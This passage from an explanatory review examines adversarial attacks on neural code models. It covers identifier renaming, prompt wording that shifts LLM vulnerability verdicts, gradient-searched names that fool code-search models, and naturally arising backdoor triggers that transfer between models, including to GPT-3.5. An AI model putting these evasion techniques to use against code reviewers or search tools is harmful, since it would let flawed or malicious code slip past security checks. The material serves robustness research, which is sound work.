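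Two attacks used both kinds of program, and neither consistently moved the models' answers toward or away from "vulnerable". Renaming variables with security-related words had little effect. The other attack added strcpy and strcat, C functions that can write past the end of a buffer, with checks that made their use safe. Qwen3, Claude and Gemini became more likely to answer "vulnerable", and the other models became less likely to. The models may have differed in whether they gave more weight to the risky functions or to the checks.

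The language models were also poor detectors on unedited code, where Wu and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66 out of 1. On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, a detector that always answered "vulnerable" would score 0.67 on the usual definition. Verdicts like these rest on little evidence, so an edit can change them easily.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (June 2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues changed only the text around the code. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. Every model flagged more of the vulnerable functions when warned that missing a flaw could lead to a security breach than when reminded that recognising safe code avoids delays. The difference ranged from 14 to 36 percentage points.

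Other text had less predictable effects. Six models flagged more of the vulnerable functions when told in the prompt that an earlier analysis had marked the code "vulnerable" than when told it had marked the code "safe", but the share flagged by GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 was about 9 percentage points lower. Models can evidently respond to the content of a claim without accepting it.

Across all models and prompts, each one-point rise in the percentage of vulnerable functions flagged came with a rise of about 0.99 points in the percentage of harmless functions flagged. The text changed how often models answered "vulnerable" but hardly improved their ability to tell vulnerable code from harmless code. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 flagged a vulnerable function only after the prompt attributed it to a senior security engineer, and it identified the actual flaw in two of them.

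These experiments changed no names, so they bear on renaming only by analogy. They show that words can shift a model's verdicts in a consistent direction without changing how well it analyses the code. A function name that suggests safety might likewise make a model slightly more likely to answer "safe", whatever the function contains. A wrong yes-or-no answer that fits the changed name is therefore weaker evidence that the model misread the code than the even_odd_count completion, where the model wrote the wrong computation.

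Shahriar and colleagues also found larger effects on flaws that require reasoning about a program's state than on flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. Changing the stated author moved detection by 17.0 points on average for the first kind and 8.6 for the second. As in the type-prediction result, words seem to matter more where the code itself provides less clear evidence.

### How programmers respond to misleading names

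Programmers rely on names too, so a model that does the same isn't obviously defective. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to understand six methods from production code, shown with either the original variable names or meaningless single letters. Parameter names mattered more than local variable names. In three of the six methods, the original names made no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to "poor and even misleading variable names".

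Programmers had written these names in working software, so misleading names also occur without an attacker, although the ones in a Face/Off test are far more extreme. The result also suggests that people can lose the benefit of good names when the names are bad. But with nine developers, the study could have found no significant difference even if there were a fairly large effect in either direction.

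The developers and the models saw different kinds of names, so their results don't show that people resist misleading names better than models do. The developers did about as well with the poor production names as with letters, but someone had chosen those names for the code they appeared in. The models did much worse with borrowed names than with placeholders, and the borrowed names came from a different program. To compare people with models, researchers would have to give both the same renamed programs.

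How much names matter to people also depends on the task. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found semantic errors about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The advantage disappeared when they searched for syntax errors, which can be found without understanding the program. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) reports controlled experiments in which variable names made no significant difference to people's ability to modify code. It also reports that people associate certain single letters with particular types and meanings, so replacing names with letters may not remove all the information the names gave.

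Given these studies, it is hard to call the influence of names a defect in itself, because names are useful evidence about most programs. Shen and colleagues take a similar view and ask whether a reader revises its conclusion when a name conflicts with the code. GPT-4o-mini often failed to do this when choosing between two descriptions, although its results with placeholders show that it could work out the answer from the rest of the code.

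The seriousness of such a failure depends on what the answer is for. For a summary, a name is evidence of what the programmer intended, even when the code does something else. But a security verdict is about what the code can do when it runs, so a reviewer who passes a vulnerable function because its name suggests safety has made a mistake, even if most human reviewers would make it too.

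## Whether a model needs the feature that can overturn its answer

GPT-4o-mini's choices between two descriptions show that names can overturn an answer that didn't depend on them. To find out how often this happens, an experimenter has to compare an attack with a test that removes the name and puts nothing misleading in its place.

Take two models that add up evidence as before and answer correctly when the total is positive, and a hostile name that contributes −5.

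| | Structure | Original name | Total | Total with name masked | Total with hostile name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Model B | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −6 |

Both models fail the attack, but only model B also fails with the name masked, so only model B needs the name.

More generally, let r be the contribution of the structure and m the lowest contribution of any name the attacker may use. A perfect attack succeeds when r + m is negative, and the model needs the name when r is negative. The attacker can always use a neutral name, which contributes 0, so m is never positive. A perfect attack therefore succeeds on every answer that needs the name, and also on those where r is at least 0 but less than −m. Even a perfect attack's success rate is thus only an upper limit on the share of answers that need the name.

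### Hiding variable names from code2vec

Yefet and colleagues ran both kinds of test on code2vec, using only methods that it had named correctly. When DAMP renamed one variable in each method, code2vec named only 6.0% of the methods correctly. When the researchers instead replaced every variable name with the symbol for an unknown name, code2vec still had an F1 score of 79.98, compared with 100 for the unedited methods.

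F1 combines precision P, the share of words in the predicted name that are right, with recall R, the share of words in the right name that the model predicts:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct name is `reverseArray` and the model predicts `reverse`, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100. A partly correct name earns partial F1, while any change in the prediction counts as a failure in the attack results, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

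A rough calculation still shows that the feature can overturn the model's answer much more often than the model needs it. Suppose every wrong name under masking got half credit. An F1 of 80 would then mean that about 60% of the names were exactly right and 40% were wrong. Since the attack changed 94% of the answers, for at least 54% of the methods the attack would have changed the answer while masking left the name correct. If wrong names got less credit, this share would be higher.

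Yefet and colleagues' defence, which hides a single out-of-place variable name, supports the same conclusion. Against an attacker that couldn't see this filter, it raised the share of answers that survived from 6.0% to 74.35%, while F1 on methods not under attack fell by only about two points. For roughly two-thirds of the methods, hiding one name was enough to protect the right answer, so the rest of the program must have supported it.

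Some of the loss under masking probably comes from unfamiliar input. The unknown symbol normally stands for a rare name, so the network would seldom have seen a method in which that symbol replaced every variable. Using one symbol for all variables also removes both the meaning of their names and the information about which uses belong to which variable. In the sorting method, `array`, `temp` and `swapped` would all look the same. Numbered placeholders such as `var0` and `var1` keep the variables distinct.

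The result also doesn't show that code2vec relies on loops and operators when variable names are missing. Masking leaves the names of called methods in place, and these can reveal a lot about what the code is for.

Yefet and colleagues also trained a new network without any variable names, and it reached an F1 of 90.40. Masked programs were familiar inputs for this network, but it had different weights and had to learn other ways of predicting method names. Its score shows that the rest of the code usually contains enough information to name these methods, but not that the original network used that information.

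The comparison also slightly favors the original network, because the researchers chose methods that it had named correctly. Another network would probably miss some of them even with the same information. But a version of code2vec that they trained with the 100,000 most common names scored 98.99, so most of the ten-point gap does seem to come from the missing names. A version limited to 10,000 names scored 92.66, only slightly more than the network with none, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from less common names.

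Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in large language models on code completion, where borrowed names reduced performance far more than placeholders did. Placeholders were more harmful in code search, perhaps because search models have to match code to a query written in words.

### Deleting code while the answer stays the same

Input reduction deletes as much of the program as possible without changing the model's answer, rather than removing a single feature. The usual method is delta debugging, which software engineers first used to shorten files that crashed the Mozilla browser.

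Suppose an invented model gives a method with these four lines the name "reverse", and needs both line 1 and line 3 to do so:

```
1  int last = items.length - 1;
2  log("started");
3  swap(items, i, last);
4  count++;
```

The algorithm first tests lines 1–2 and lines 3–4 separately. Neither half produces "reverse", so it splits the program into four single lines. None of these is enough by itself, so it tries deleting one line at a time. Deleting line 1 changes the answer, but deleting line 2 doesn't, so the algorithm continues with lines 1, 3 and 4. It then finds that it can delete line 4 but not line 1 or line 3, and stops. The result is called 1-minimal, which means deleting any one remaining part would change the answer. A different order of deletions might have led to a shorter program.

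Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied this method to four networks. One of their examples is an Android method, `onCreate`, which calls the parent class's `onCreate` and then sets up the screen. The algorithm deleted the code for the screen and shortened `super`, the word that refers to the parent class, to `s`. With only a call to `onCreate` left in the body, code2vec still predicted the right name with a probability of 0.79.

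Rabin and colleagues call this a shortcut, but they acknowledge that a programmer might use the same clue, since such a call usually appears in a method of the same name. A small remaining program therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned poorly.

On average, the algorithm deleted 62% of the tokens for code2vec and 61% for code2seq. For the other two networks, which had to find a wrongly used variable and choose its replacement, it deleted 94% and 89% of the tokens it was allowed to remove. But it had to keep every occurrence of a variable, so this part of the experiment couldn't show whether these networks needed variable names. Across all the networks, programs with wrong answers could be reduced by 64.8%, about as far as those with right answers (62.9%).

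The code left after reduction is enough for the model to give the same answer, but the model may not need that code in the full program. For a method that code2vec correctly named "main", deleting whole parts of the syntax tree left an empty method with a parameter called `args`. Deleting individual characters instead left a call to `Main` and shortened the parameter's name to `r`. Code2vec therefore needed only one of the two clues, the name `args` or the call to `Main`, to predict "main".

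Reduced programs also look less like real code than most adversarial programs do. A model has to give some answer even to a meaningless fragment, and for a yes-or-no question it might give the same answer to an empty file. Before concluding that a fragment explains the answer, experimenters should check how the model answers for unrelated fragments of similar length.

The technique is harder to apply to a large language model that writes a summary or a function. In the naming task, Rabin and colleagues had to construct an average of about 350 shortened candidates for each method. With open-ended answers, each test would also need a rule for deciding whether two different texts count as the same answer.

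### Testing what reduction leaves behind

In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) tested whether the remaining tokens matter in the full program by using them to choose which variables to rename. They deleted only whole parts of the syntax tree, so every reduced program was valid, compared with only around 10% under the earlier method. For each of ten common method names, they listed as "key" any token that remained in at least half of the reduced programs. The list for "main" included `args`.

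Variables were renamed to `var` one at a time to check whether the model's answer changed. In the table, the rows for other variables show the results for all variables minus those for key variables.

| Model | Variable renamed | Edited programs | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2vec | Key variable | 320 | 58 (18.1%) |
| Code2vec | Other variable | 591 | 39 (6.6%) |
| Code2vec | Any variable in a reduced program | 253 | 118 (46.6%) |
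| Code2seq | Key variable | 211 | 80 (37.9%) |
| Code2seq | Other variable | 447 | 13 (2.9%) |
| Code2seq | Any variable in a reduced program | 160 | 104 (65.0%) |

Across both ways of reducing programs, the researchers report 10% more wrong predictions from 50% fewer edited programs. The 10% is the rise in the failure rate, from about 12% to 22%. The number of failures fell from 434 to 347 because the researchers tried only half as many edits. Reduction still helped find important variables, since half of the edits caused four-fifths of the failures.

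Replacing a variable's name with `var` is closer to masking the name than to attacking the model, although the researchers call these edits adversarial. The models usually gave the same answer even when the variable was on the key list, so they seldom needed that particular name. The same edit changed the answer much more often in reduced programs, as we would expect if the full program contained other evidence for the answer and reduction had deleted it.

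In vulnerability detection, researchers can also check whether the remaining code contains the flaw that made the answer correct. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, shortened programs that three detectors had correctly flagged as vulnerable. They required every shortened program to compile and used the analysis tool Infer to check whether the original flaw remained.

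One program copied 11 items into a space for 10. The reduced version no longer copied anything, but the detector still flagged it as vulnerable. To measure how often this happened, the researchers compared ordinary recall, the share of vulnerable programs that a detector flags, with signal-aware recall, which counts a flagged program only if its reduced version still contains the flaw.

| Test programs | Recall of the three detectors | Signal-aware recall |
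|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (generated programs) | 95.4–99.7% | 58.4–62.7% |
| Juliet (test suite for analysis tools) | 98.6–99.9% | 76.0–77.0% |
| Code from GitHub projects | 54.9–69.8% | 46.2–60.8% |

The flaw had disappeared from 37–39% of the s-bAbI programs that the detectors had correctly flagged, and from 13–16% of those in the GitHub code. For these programs, the detectors didn't need the flaw to report one. They were more than 97% accurate on the generated programs and the test suite, so they weren't calling everything vulnerable. Their accuracy on the GitHub code was only 57–60%, which makes the GitHub results harder to interpret.

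Two of the three detectors never received the original variable and function names, because the researchers replaced them with generic tokens before training. A model can therefore rely on irrelevant features even if it doesn't use names. An attack that only renamed variables and functions would not have revealed this reliance.

These studies are from 2020 to 2022 and used networks far smaller than current language models, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for newer systems. But the distinction between code that is enough to produce an answer and code that the model needs to produce it applies to models of any size.

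### Counterfactual explanations

An adversarial program also resembles a counterfactual explanation, which is a description of what would have had to be different for a model to give another answer. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates the difference with a loan application. A counterfactual explanation might be that the applicant would have received the loan if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. If she could also get the loan by falsely claiming to own two more pets, that would be an adversarial example.

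The same calculation can produce both. It searches for a new input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), w).

The first term keeps x′ close to the original input x, the second moves the model's answer toward the desired answer w, and λ sets the balance between them. Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations still differ in their relation to the true answer and in how strictly x′ must be the closest possible alternative. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas the new answer in a counterfactual explanation can be correct.

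Other researchers describe the relation between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differently. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) describes the two as formally equivalent and attributes the difference to the meaning of what changes. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which common methods for producing them are equivalent.

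For code, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, give three conditions. Let M(P) be the model's answer for program P, G(P) the right answer, and π(P) the edited program. Then π is a counterfactual explanation if

1. M(P) ≠ M(π(P)),
2. G(P) ≠ G(π(P)), and
3. π(P) could plausibly come from the same kind of code as the training data.

Renaming `array` to `ttypes` meets the first condition but not the second, because the method still sorts. It probably fails the third as well. A natural renaming like ALERT's may meet the first and third, but it also fails the second because the right answer stays the same.

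Cito and colleagues tested their method on models used at Facebook to review code changes. In one example, a programmer had replaced an efficient call, `genStoreHandle`, with a more general one, `genHandle`, and the model predicted that this would slow the software down. Replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` reversed the prediction, which helped the programmer see where to look. Making the function return `await 5` also reversed it, but the researchers reject this as an explanation because the resulting code is nonsensical.

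Their algorithm hides a few tokens, uses a language model to generate plausible replacements, and keeps those that change the prediction. It can't check the second condition because it has no correct answer for the edited program to compare against. The researchers argue that an accurate model will usually be right about natural code, so if its answer changes, the right answer has probably changed too.

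ALERT gives a reason to doubt this argument. Replacing names in programs with its natural-looking alternatives changed more than a quarter of a clone detector's correct answers, although the detector was about 97% accurate on unedited programs. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model is right about the programs a search selects, so the algorithm could return an adversarial program as an explanation.

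One of Cito and colleagues' examples may have this problem. Their algorithm reversed a model's prediction about whether a change let unsafe data spread through a program, and they conclude that the model had based its decision on the variable name `content`. If the edit only renamed the variable, the data would still flow the same way and the right answer wouldn't change. The edit would then reveal a weakness of the model, but it wouldn't meet the second condition.

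Three Facebook employees found the explanations useful for 25 of 30 predictions and correctly judged whether the prediction was right for 26 of the 30. They were especially likely to distrust a prediction when its explanation made no sense. This helps in practice, but people can find an explanation convincing even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

Counterfactual explanations don't show that a model needs a feature either, because they replace one piece of code with another. When `genSimple` replaced `genHandle`, the prediction may have changed because the model associates `genHandle` with slow code, or because it associates `genSimple` with fast code. Deleting the call would help distinguish these possibilities.

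Cito and colleagues compared replacing parts of the code with deleting them on 11 code changes. In four, replacement found an explanation but deletion did not. In these cases, it seems that a feature could overturn the model's answer even though the model didn't need it to reach that answer. However, the researchers had selected changes for which replacement worked, and the deletion method was a greedy search that could have missed some combinations.

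### A formal link between explanations and adversarial examples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used mathematical logic to prove, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, that explanations and adversarial examples can each be computed from the other. Their result concerned explanations that aren't tied to a particular input. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from a later version for single inputs, which applies to questions such as why a model named a particular method "sort".

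In this version, an explanation is a set of parts that, if left unchanged, guarantees the model's answer whatever happens to the other parts. A contrastive set is a set of parts that an attacker could change to get a different answer. Each kind of set is minimal, meaning that no part can be left out. By the theorem, the explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one part with every contrastive set, and the same holds if explanations and contrastive sets are swapped.

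Suppose model A's evidence comes from three parts of a program, and that changes to each part can lower its contribution as follows.

| Part | Original contribution | Lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter name | 1 | −5 |
| Loops | 2 | −1 |
| Called methods | 1 | −1 |

The original total is 4. Changing the name alone can lower it to −2, so the name is a contrastive set. Changing only the loops leaves a total of at least 1, and changing only the called methods leaves at least 2. Changing both can lower the total to −1, so together they form another contrastive set.

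An explanation must include the name and either the loops or the called methods. For example, if the name and loops stay fixed, the total can't fall below 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

*Towards Formal XAI* (2022) states that if changing one part of the input can change the answer, that part belongs to every explanation, which is the special case that matters most for renaming. An explanation that left the part out would guarantee the answer even when that part changed, which is a contradiction. By this definition, the name `array` belongs to every explanation of why code2vec answered "sort", because changing it to `ttypes` changed the answer to "contains".

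The theorem connects attacks with what must stay fixed to prevent a failure, which is different from what the model needs. It therefore doesn't prove that adversarial renaming reveals what a model relies on. In the example, the model still has a total of 3 with the name masked, so it doesn't need the name. The name belongs to every explanation because an explanation has to guarantee the answer against every possible replacement, even the one an attacker would choose.

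The explanations also depend on which changes are allowed. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that the same relation holds when changes must stay within a chosen distance of the original input. Suppose a similar limit rules out unnatural names, and the worst natural name contributes −0.5. If the loops stay fixed, the total can't fall below −0.5 + 2 − 1 = 0.5, so changing the name alone can no longer reverse the answer, and the loops are now an explanation by themselves. Two people can disagree about whether a name belongs to every explanation because they disagree about which names to allow.

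A successful attack provides only part of an explanation. Every explanation must include the name the attack changed, or at least one of the names if it changed five, as MHM might. Calculating a complete explanation this way requires all the contrastive sets. Combining them is computationally hard, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can manage it in practice. For a model like code2vec, with about 350 million weights and a huge number of possible names, even finding all the contrastive sets would be extremely difficult.

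### When attribution scores predict attack success

Attribution scores estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the model's answer. A simple way to calculate them is to mask one part at a time and record how far the evidence for the answer falls. In the two-part version of model A, the name would get a score of 1 and the structure a score of 3. The name may still be the better target for an attack, because a new name can lower the total by 6, while small rewrites that preserve the program's behaviour may hardly affect the structure's contribution.

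An attribution score measures what a part contributes now, while an attack's success also depends on how much harm a replacement can do. Attribution and attacks will rank parts similarly if the parts that contribute most can also do the most harm when replaced. If a part's attribution is larger than the total evidence for the answer, masking that part changes the answer, so an attacker can succeed with a neutral replacement. In model B, for example, the name contributes 2 and the total is 1. However, a low attribution score does not guarantee that an attack will fail.

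Attribution scores for the original program don't cover a name that an attacker adds, such as `upperhexdigits`. They can also be low for an existing variable even when renaming it would change the model's answer. Randomly renaming an unrelated variable rarely changed GGNN's answers, so the original name can't have contributed much in most programs. But DAMP often found a new name that did change the answer.

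Gradients can be used for attribution as well as attacks. In DAMP, the gradient's entry for the current name roughly measures how much that name contributes to the model's output, while the attacker uses the entries for other names to find the replacement likely to change the output most. The same gradient can therefore indicate that the current name matters little and that another name would change the output greatly.

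Attribution can still help an attacker choose which variable to rename. Renaming a key variable, one that usually survived reduction, was almost three times as likely to change code2vec's answer as renaming another variable, and about 13 times as likely to change code2seq's. The replacement here was always `var`, so the changes came mostly from losing the original name. Attribution should be less useful when the attacker can search for the most harmful replacement.

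Some researchers also use a network's attention weights, such as the weights αᵢ in code2vec, as attribution scores. Rabin and colleagues compared the tokens with the highest attention to those left after reduction. On average, 64% of the remaining tokens also had high attention in code2vec, 73% in code2seq and 86% in the transformer. The code2vec figure is less impressive than it looks, because reduction left about 38% of the tokens, and a random selection of the same size would have included about 38% of them.

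## Whether failures require a search and carry over to other programs and models

How much an adversarial failure reveals also depends on how hard the edit was to find and whether it works on other programs and models. If random edits cause failures about as often as optimised ones, the weakness is broad and probably affects the model's behaviour on ordinary code too. If only a search finds harmful edits, such edits may be rare. An edit that works on many programs and models more likely exploits a pattern that the models have all learned, because an accident in one network's weights should rarely affect another network.

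Neither fact settles the dispute alone. A model that almost any disturbance can upset will fail under random renaming whether or not it relies on what names mean. An edit may also fool a second model by luck, so transfer needs a baseline:

P(second model fails | edit found on the first) − P(second model fails | random edit of the same kind).

If names found by searching on one model break 35% of a second model's answers, and random names break 30%, the search added only five percentage points.

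### Random names against a gradient search

The table makes the first comparison using the untargeted attacks by Yefet and colleagues. It shows the share of correct answers that stayed correct when each way of choosing names had the same number of tries.

| Network and edit | Random | Co-occurrence | Gradient search (DAMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2vec, rename a variable | 34.10% | 53.53% | 6.00% |
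| Code2vec, add an unused variable | 54.90% | 84.00% | 21.83% |
| GGNN, rename a variable | 96.24% | not tested | 57.99% |
| GNN-FiLM, rename a variable | 95.56% | not tested | 83.55% |

Code2vec's weakness is broad. If each method received six independent random names and a share s of the answers stayed the same under all six, the average failure rate for a single name is at least 1 − s^(1/6), which is about 16% for renaming and 10% for adding an unused variable. The 10% figure is more striking because adding an unused variable removes nothing from the method. Some of these failures may be mild, since a change from "sort" to "sortArray" would count as a failure.

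DAMP's search still caused errors on at least 82% of the answers that stayed correct under random renaming. Co-occurrence names were less effective than random ones, so learned associations with labels probably don't explain most of code2vec's untargeted failures.

In the graph networks, most failures required a search, so harmful names do look like rare points.

Differences in design explain part of the contrast. Code2vec averages its paths in a single step, whereas GGNN and GNN-FiLM pass information along the program's graph in 6 and 10 rounds, respectively. Code2vec is also far larger than the graph networks, which have about 1.6 million and 11.5 million weights, and it chooses among so many possible answers that a small disturbance can easily move a different one to the top. GNN-FiLM may limit the influence of a single adversarial name because it computes each message from both ends of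 a link, whereas GGNN uses only the sending end.

The tests differed too, since code2vec's random names were real names from its vocabulary, while the graph networks received random characters that usually spell nothing. The attacks on the graph networks also renamed only an unrelated variable, leaving the correct variable and the chosen wrong one unchanged. The gap between 34% and 96% therefore doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone. Testing GGNN with random real names would show how much of its resistance came from the strings being meaningless.

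Random edits can also have far less effect than optimised ones on large language models, as Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*.

### Ordinary and directed changes to compiled code

Security analysts often have only the compiled program, without the programmer's variable names. Some use neural networks to decide whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six such models with edits that don't change what the code does.

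Some of the edits were ordinary transformations, which the researchers applied without querying the models. One group of transformations replaced instructions with equivalent ones, reordered independent instructions or swapped registers. Another transformation reordered a function's basic blocks, the stretches of instructions that always run from start to finish. The table shows recall, the share of matching pairs that each model recognised.

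| Model | Instructions changed: before | Instructions changed: after | Blocks reordered: before | Blocks reordered: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 94.3% | 56.4% | 95.2% | 90.7% |
| Gemini | 88.6% | 55.4% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| Asm2Vec | 81.9% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| SAFE | 78.2% | 50.9% | 76.2% | 69.5% |
| Trex | 90.5% | 83.1% | 89.7% | 86.1% |
| BinShot | 95.3% | 27.1% | 97.2% | 3.6% |

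Reordering the blocks of code made BinShot lose almost all its matches but barely affected Genius and Gemini. Those two models use the control-flow graph, which records which blocks can run after which, and BinShot doesn't. The failure occurred on nearly every pair without any search, and the missing graph explains it, so it shows that BinShot relies on block order.

The researchers also tried to make the model rate different functions as similar, which required a directed search. The search added instructions that never run, one at a time, each time keeping the candidate that most raised the similarity score. It succeeded in up to 100% of cases, with an average of only 14.75 added instructions.

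Almost any change can make two matching functions look less alike, but only particular changes make unrelated functions look more alike, so the experiments don't compare random and optimised edits on equal terms. A fairer control would insert random instructions and count how often unrelated functions then match. The search also drew its candidates from the instructions of the function it was imitating, so some of its success may have come from inserted code that never runs but does resemble that function.

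### One edit on many programs

Yefet and colleagues found one unused variable that misled code2vec on several methods. When they added `int introsorter = 0;` to a method that reverses an array and to another that searches for an element, code2vec changed its prediction for both to "sort", with a probability of 100%. Introsort is a sorting algorithm, so code2vec had probably seen the name in sorting code.

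The researchers report that, apart from a few such cases, their adversarial edits generally did not transfer to other programs. But their co-occurrence attack tries the same few names on every method for a given label, and its success with "mergeFrom" and "run" means that code2vec responds to a few names in many different methods. It can do so because the weights on its paths sum to one, so a new name that attracts a large weight leaves less for the rest of the program.

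They also found no significant evidence of transfer between models trained on the same dataset, for example from GNN-FiLM to GGNN. This fits the reading that strings like scsqbhj exploit peculiarities of one network. It also means shared training data isn't enough to make edits transfer.

### Edits that carry over between search models

Code search gives the opposite result. Wang and colleagues renamed identifiers in irrelevant code to make it look more similar to a query. They chose most of the names using CodeT5+, a model with 110 million weights. They then tested the renamed code on models they had not used to choose names, including Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times larger than CodeT5+, and the closed model Voyage-code-3.

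Similarity scores spread out more in some models than in others, so a gain of 20 points can be large in one and modest in another. The table therefore compares the average gain with the usual gap between the scores of correct and irrelevant code. A gain as large as that gap makes irrelevant code score about as high as correct code. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Python: usual gap | Python: gain | C++: usual gap | C++: gain |
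|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (used to choose names) | 33.6 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| OASIS | 21.4 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 13.1 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.8 | 39.3 | 48.3 | 24.7 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 33.9 | 14.0 |

On Python, the edits closed at least 80% of the gap in every model. On C++, they closed nearly all of it in CodeT5+ but only 41–51% in the other models, so part of what the search found was specific to CodeT5+.

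The effect on search results depends on how many edited programs compete with the right one. When the researchers edited 10% of the irrelevant candidates for each query, Voyage-code-3's ranking score on Python (the average of 1/rank, times 100) fell from 87.1 to 9.5. In a test that was harder for the attacker, 20 queries searched the same 500 programs, and only one edited program targeted each query. CodeT5+'s score fell by 38.2 points, OASIS's by 11.9 and Nomic's by 14.4. The right program usually stayed in the top five.

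The attack also misled general-purpose language models, which had to pick the function that matched a description. Two wrong candidates were replaced with edited versions. Further tests removed parts of the attack one at a time: the gradient, the preference for words similar to the query, and the rule that new names keep the old naming style. The accuracies below are averages over five programming languages.

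| Version of the attack | Gain on CodeT5+ | Gain on Nomic | GPT-5.4-mini accuracy | Gemini-3.1-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Full attack | 38.9 | 39.3 | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Without gradient | 30.9 | 35.4 | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Without query words | 30.9 | 22.7 | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Without naming style | 39.5 | 40.0 | 90.4% | 91.4% |

On CodeT5+, choosing names without the gradient reduced the effect as much as choosing them without the preference for query words. On Nomic, names chosen without the gradient kept 90% of the effect, while names chosen without that preference kept only 58%. The resemblance between the new names and the query therefore carried over best. The language models were also much less affected by badly formed names than by natural-looking ones, which is hard to explain if they were merely fragile on strange input.

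Results with paraphrased queries support the same conclusion. After settling on the edits, the researchers reworded each query so that about 35–41% of its words were new. Most gains changed little, and they conclude that the edits target the query's intent. However, CodeT5+'s gain on C++ fell from 26.6 to 10.6, while OASIS's barely changed (13.1 to 13.0). CodeT5+, which had guided the search, was the most sensitive to the exact wording, as we would expect if the edits combined an association shared across models with a close fit to CodeT5+ itself.

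Wang and colleagues also adapted DAMP to code search, without the preference for query words. Edits made on OASIS raised its similarity scores by 10.5 points and those of the other three models by 10.8 to 16.2, so names chosen by gradient can transfer, at least on this task. Using the gradient alone may already have produced words related to the query, since in 83% of cases the replacements chosen by the full attack on CodeT5+ were among the 20 ranked highest by gradient.

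Transfer is good evidence that these models all rely on names. It doesn't show that they rely on names too much, because names are a legitimate signal in code search.

### Triggers in models that nobody tampered with

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched normally trained models for names that work like the triggers planted in a poisoning attack. They call these weaknesses natural backdoors. For a chosen answer w, they searched for a name t that minimises

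E[L(f(x with t), w)], averaged over programs x.

A name that does well on this measure must work on many programs, so the search looks for transfer from the start.

The triggers' success varied greatly. In vulnerability detection, they changed between 3% and 74% of the relevant verdicts, depending on the model and the direction of the change. The detectors were only 60–66% accurate, but low accuracy can't fully explain the changed verdicts, because the least accurate detector, CodeT5, was also the hardest to mislead. In summarisation, where a trigger had to make the model replace a word such as "open" with its opposite, success rates ranged from 1% to 22%.

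The researchers then retrained a CodeBERT vulnerability detector while varying seven settings, such as the batch size and learning rate. The old triggers still worked about 40% of the time, roughly as often as before. The triggers can't have depended on chance effects in one training run, although every version started from the same pre-trained model and used the same data.

Triggers also transferred between CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder when the three were fine-tuned on the same data, and between versions of one model fine-tuned on Python and Java, though they were usually weaker on the new model. To attack GPT-3.5, the researchers trained a small model to imitate its summaries and searched for triggers on that model. They tried three of these triggers on GPT-3.5. One worked in 12% of cases, and the other two failed.

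To find out where the triggers came from, Chen and colleagues looked for words in code that occur unusually often with a given word in the code's description. One trigger for queries about files was `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`. The association between its last word, "filename", and "file" was 6.5 standard deviations above the average for words in the code. The full trigger moved code to an average position 31% of the way down the results, compared with 41% when "filename" was removed. Removing the other words generally had a much smaller effect.

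This is direct evidence that a learned association contributed to the failures. But the five most strongly associated words worked only slightly better as a trigger than five random words, and much worse than the trigger from the search. The association seems to have been necessary for the full effect, but the attack also needed a combination that only the search found, so each of the two readings describes part of the trigger.

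Chen and colleagues argue that these triggers come from patterns in normal training data, unlike universal perturbations, which are changes optimised to mislead a model on many inputs. Their claim is plausible for "filename", which occurs in 3.66% of the Python functions they examined. In one case, renaming `path` to `filename` moved code containing a hard-coded secret from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file". A programmer could easily make that change by chance. The claim is less plausible for `jupyter_eid`, a trigger for one of the summarisation models. The researchers show that "jupyter" and "eid" each occur in real code and sometimes appear in the same file, but not that anyone joins them into one name.

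### Other explanations of transfer

Wang and colleagues say that the cause of transfer remains unclear and suggest overlapping pre-training data as one possibility. They couldn't check this because few of the models they tested have public training data. Chen and colleagues found the strongest transfer between models that shared fine-tuning data, which fits the suggestion.

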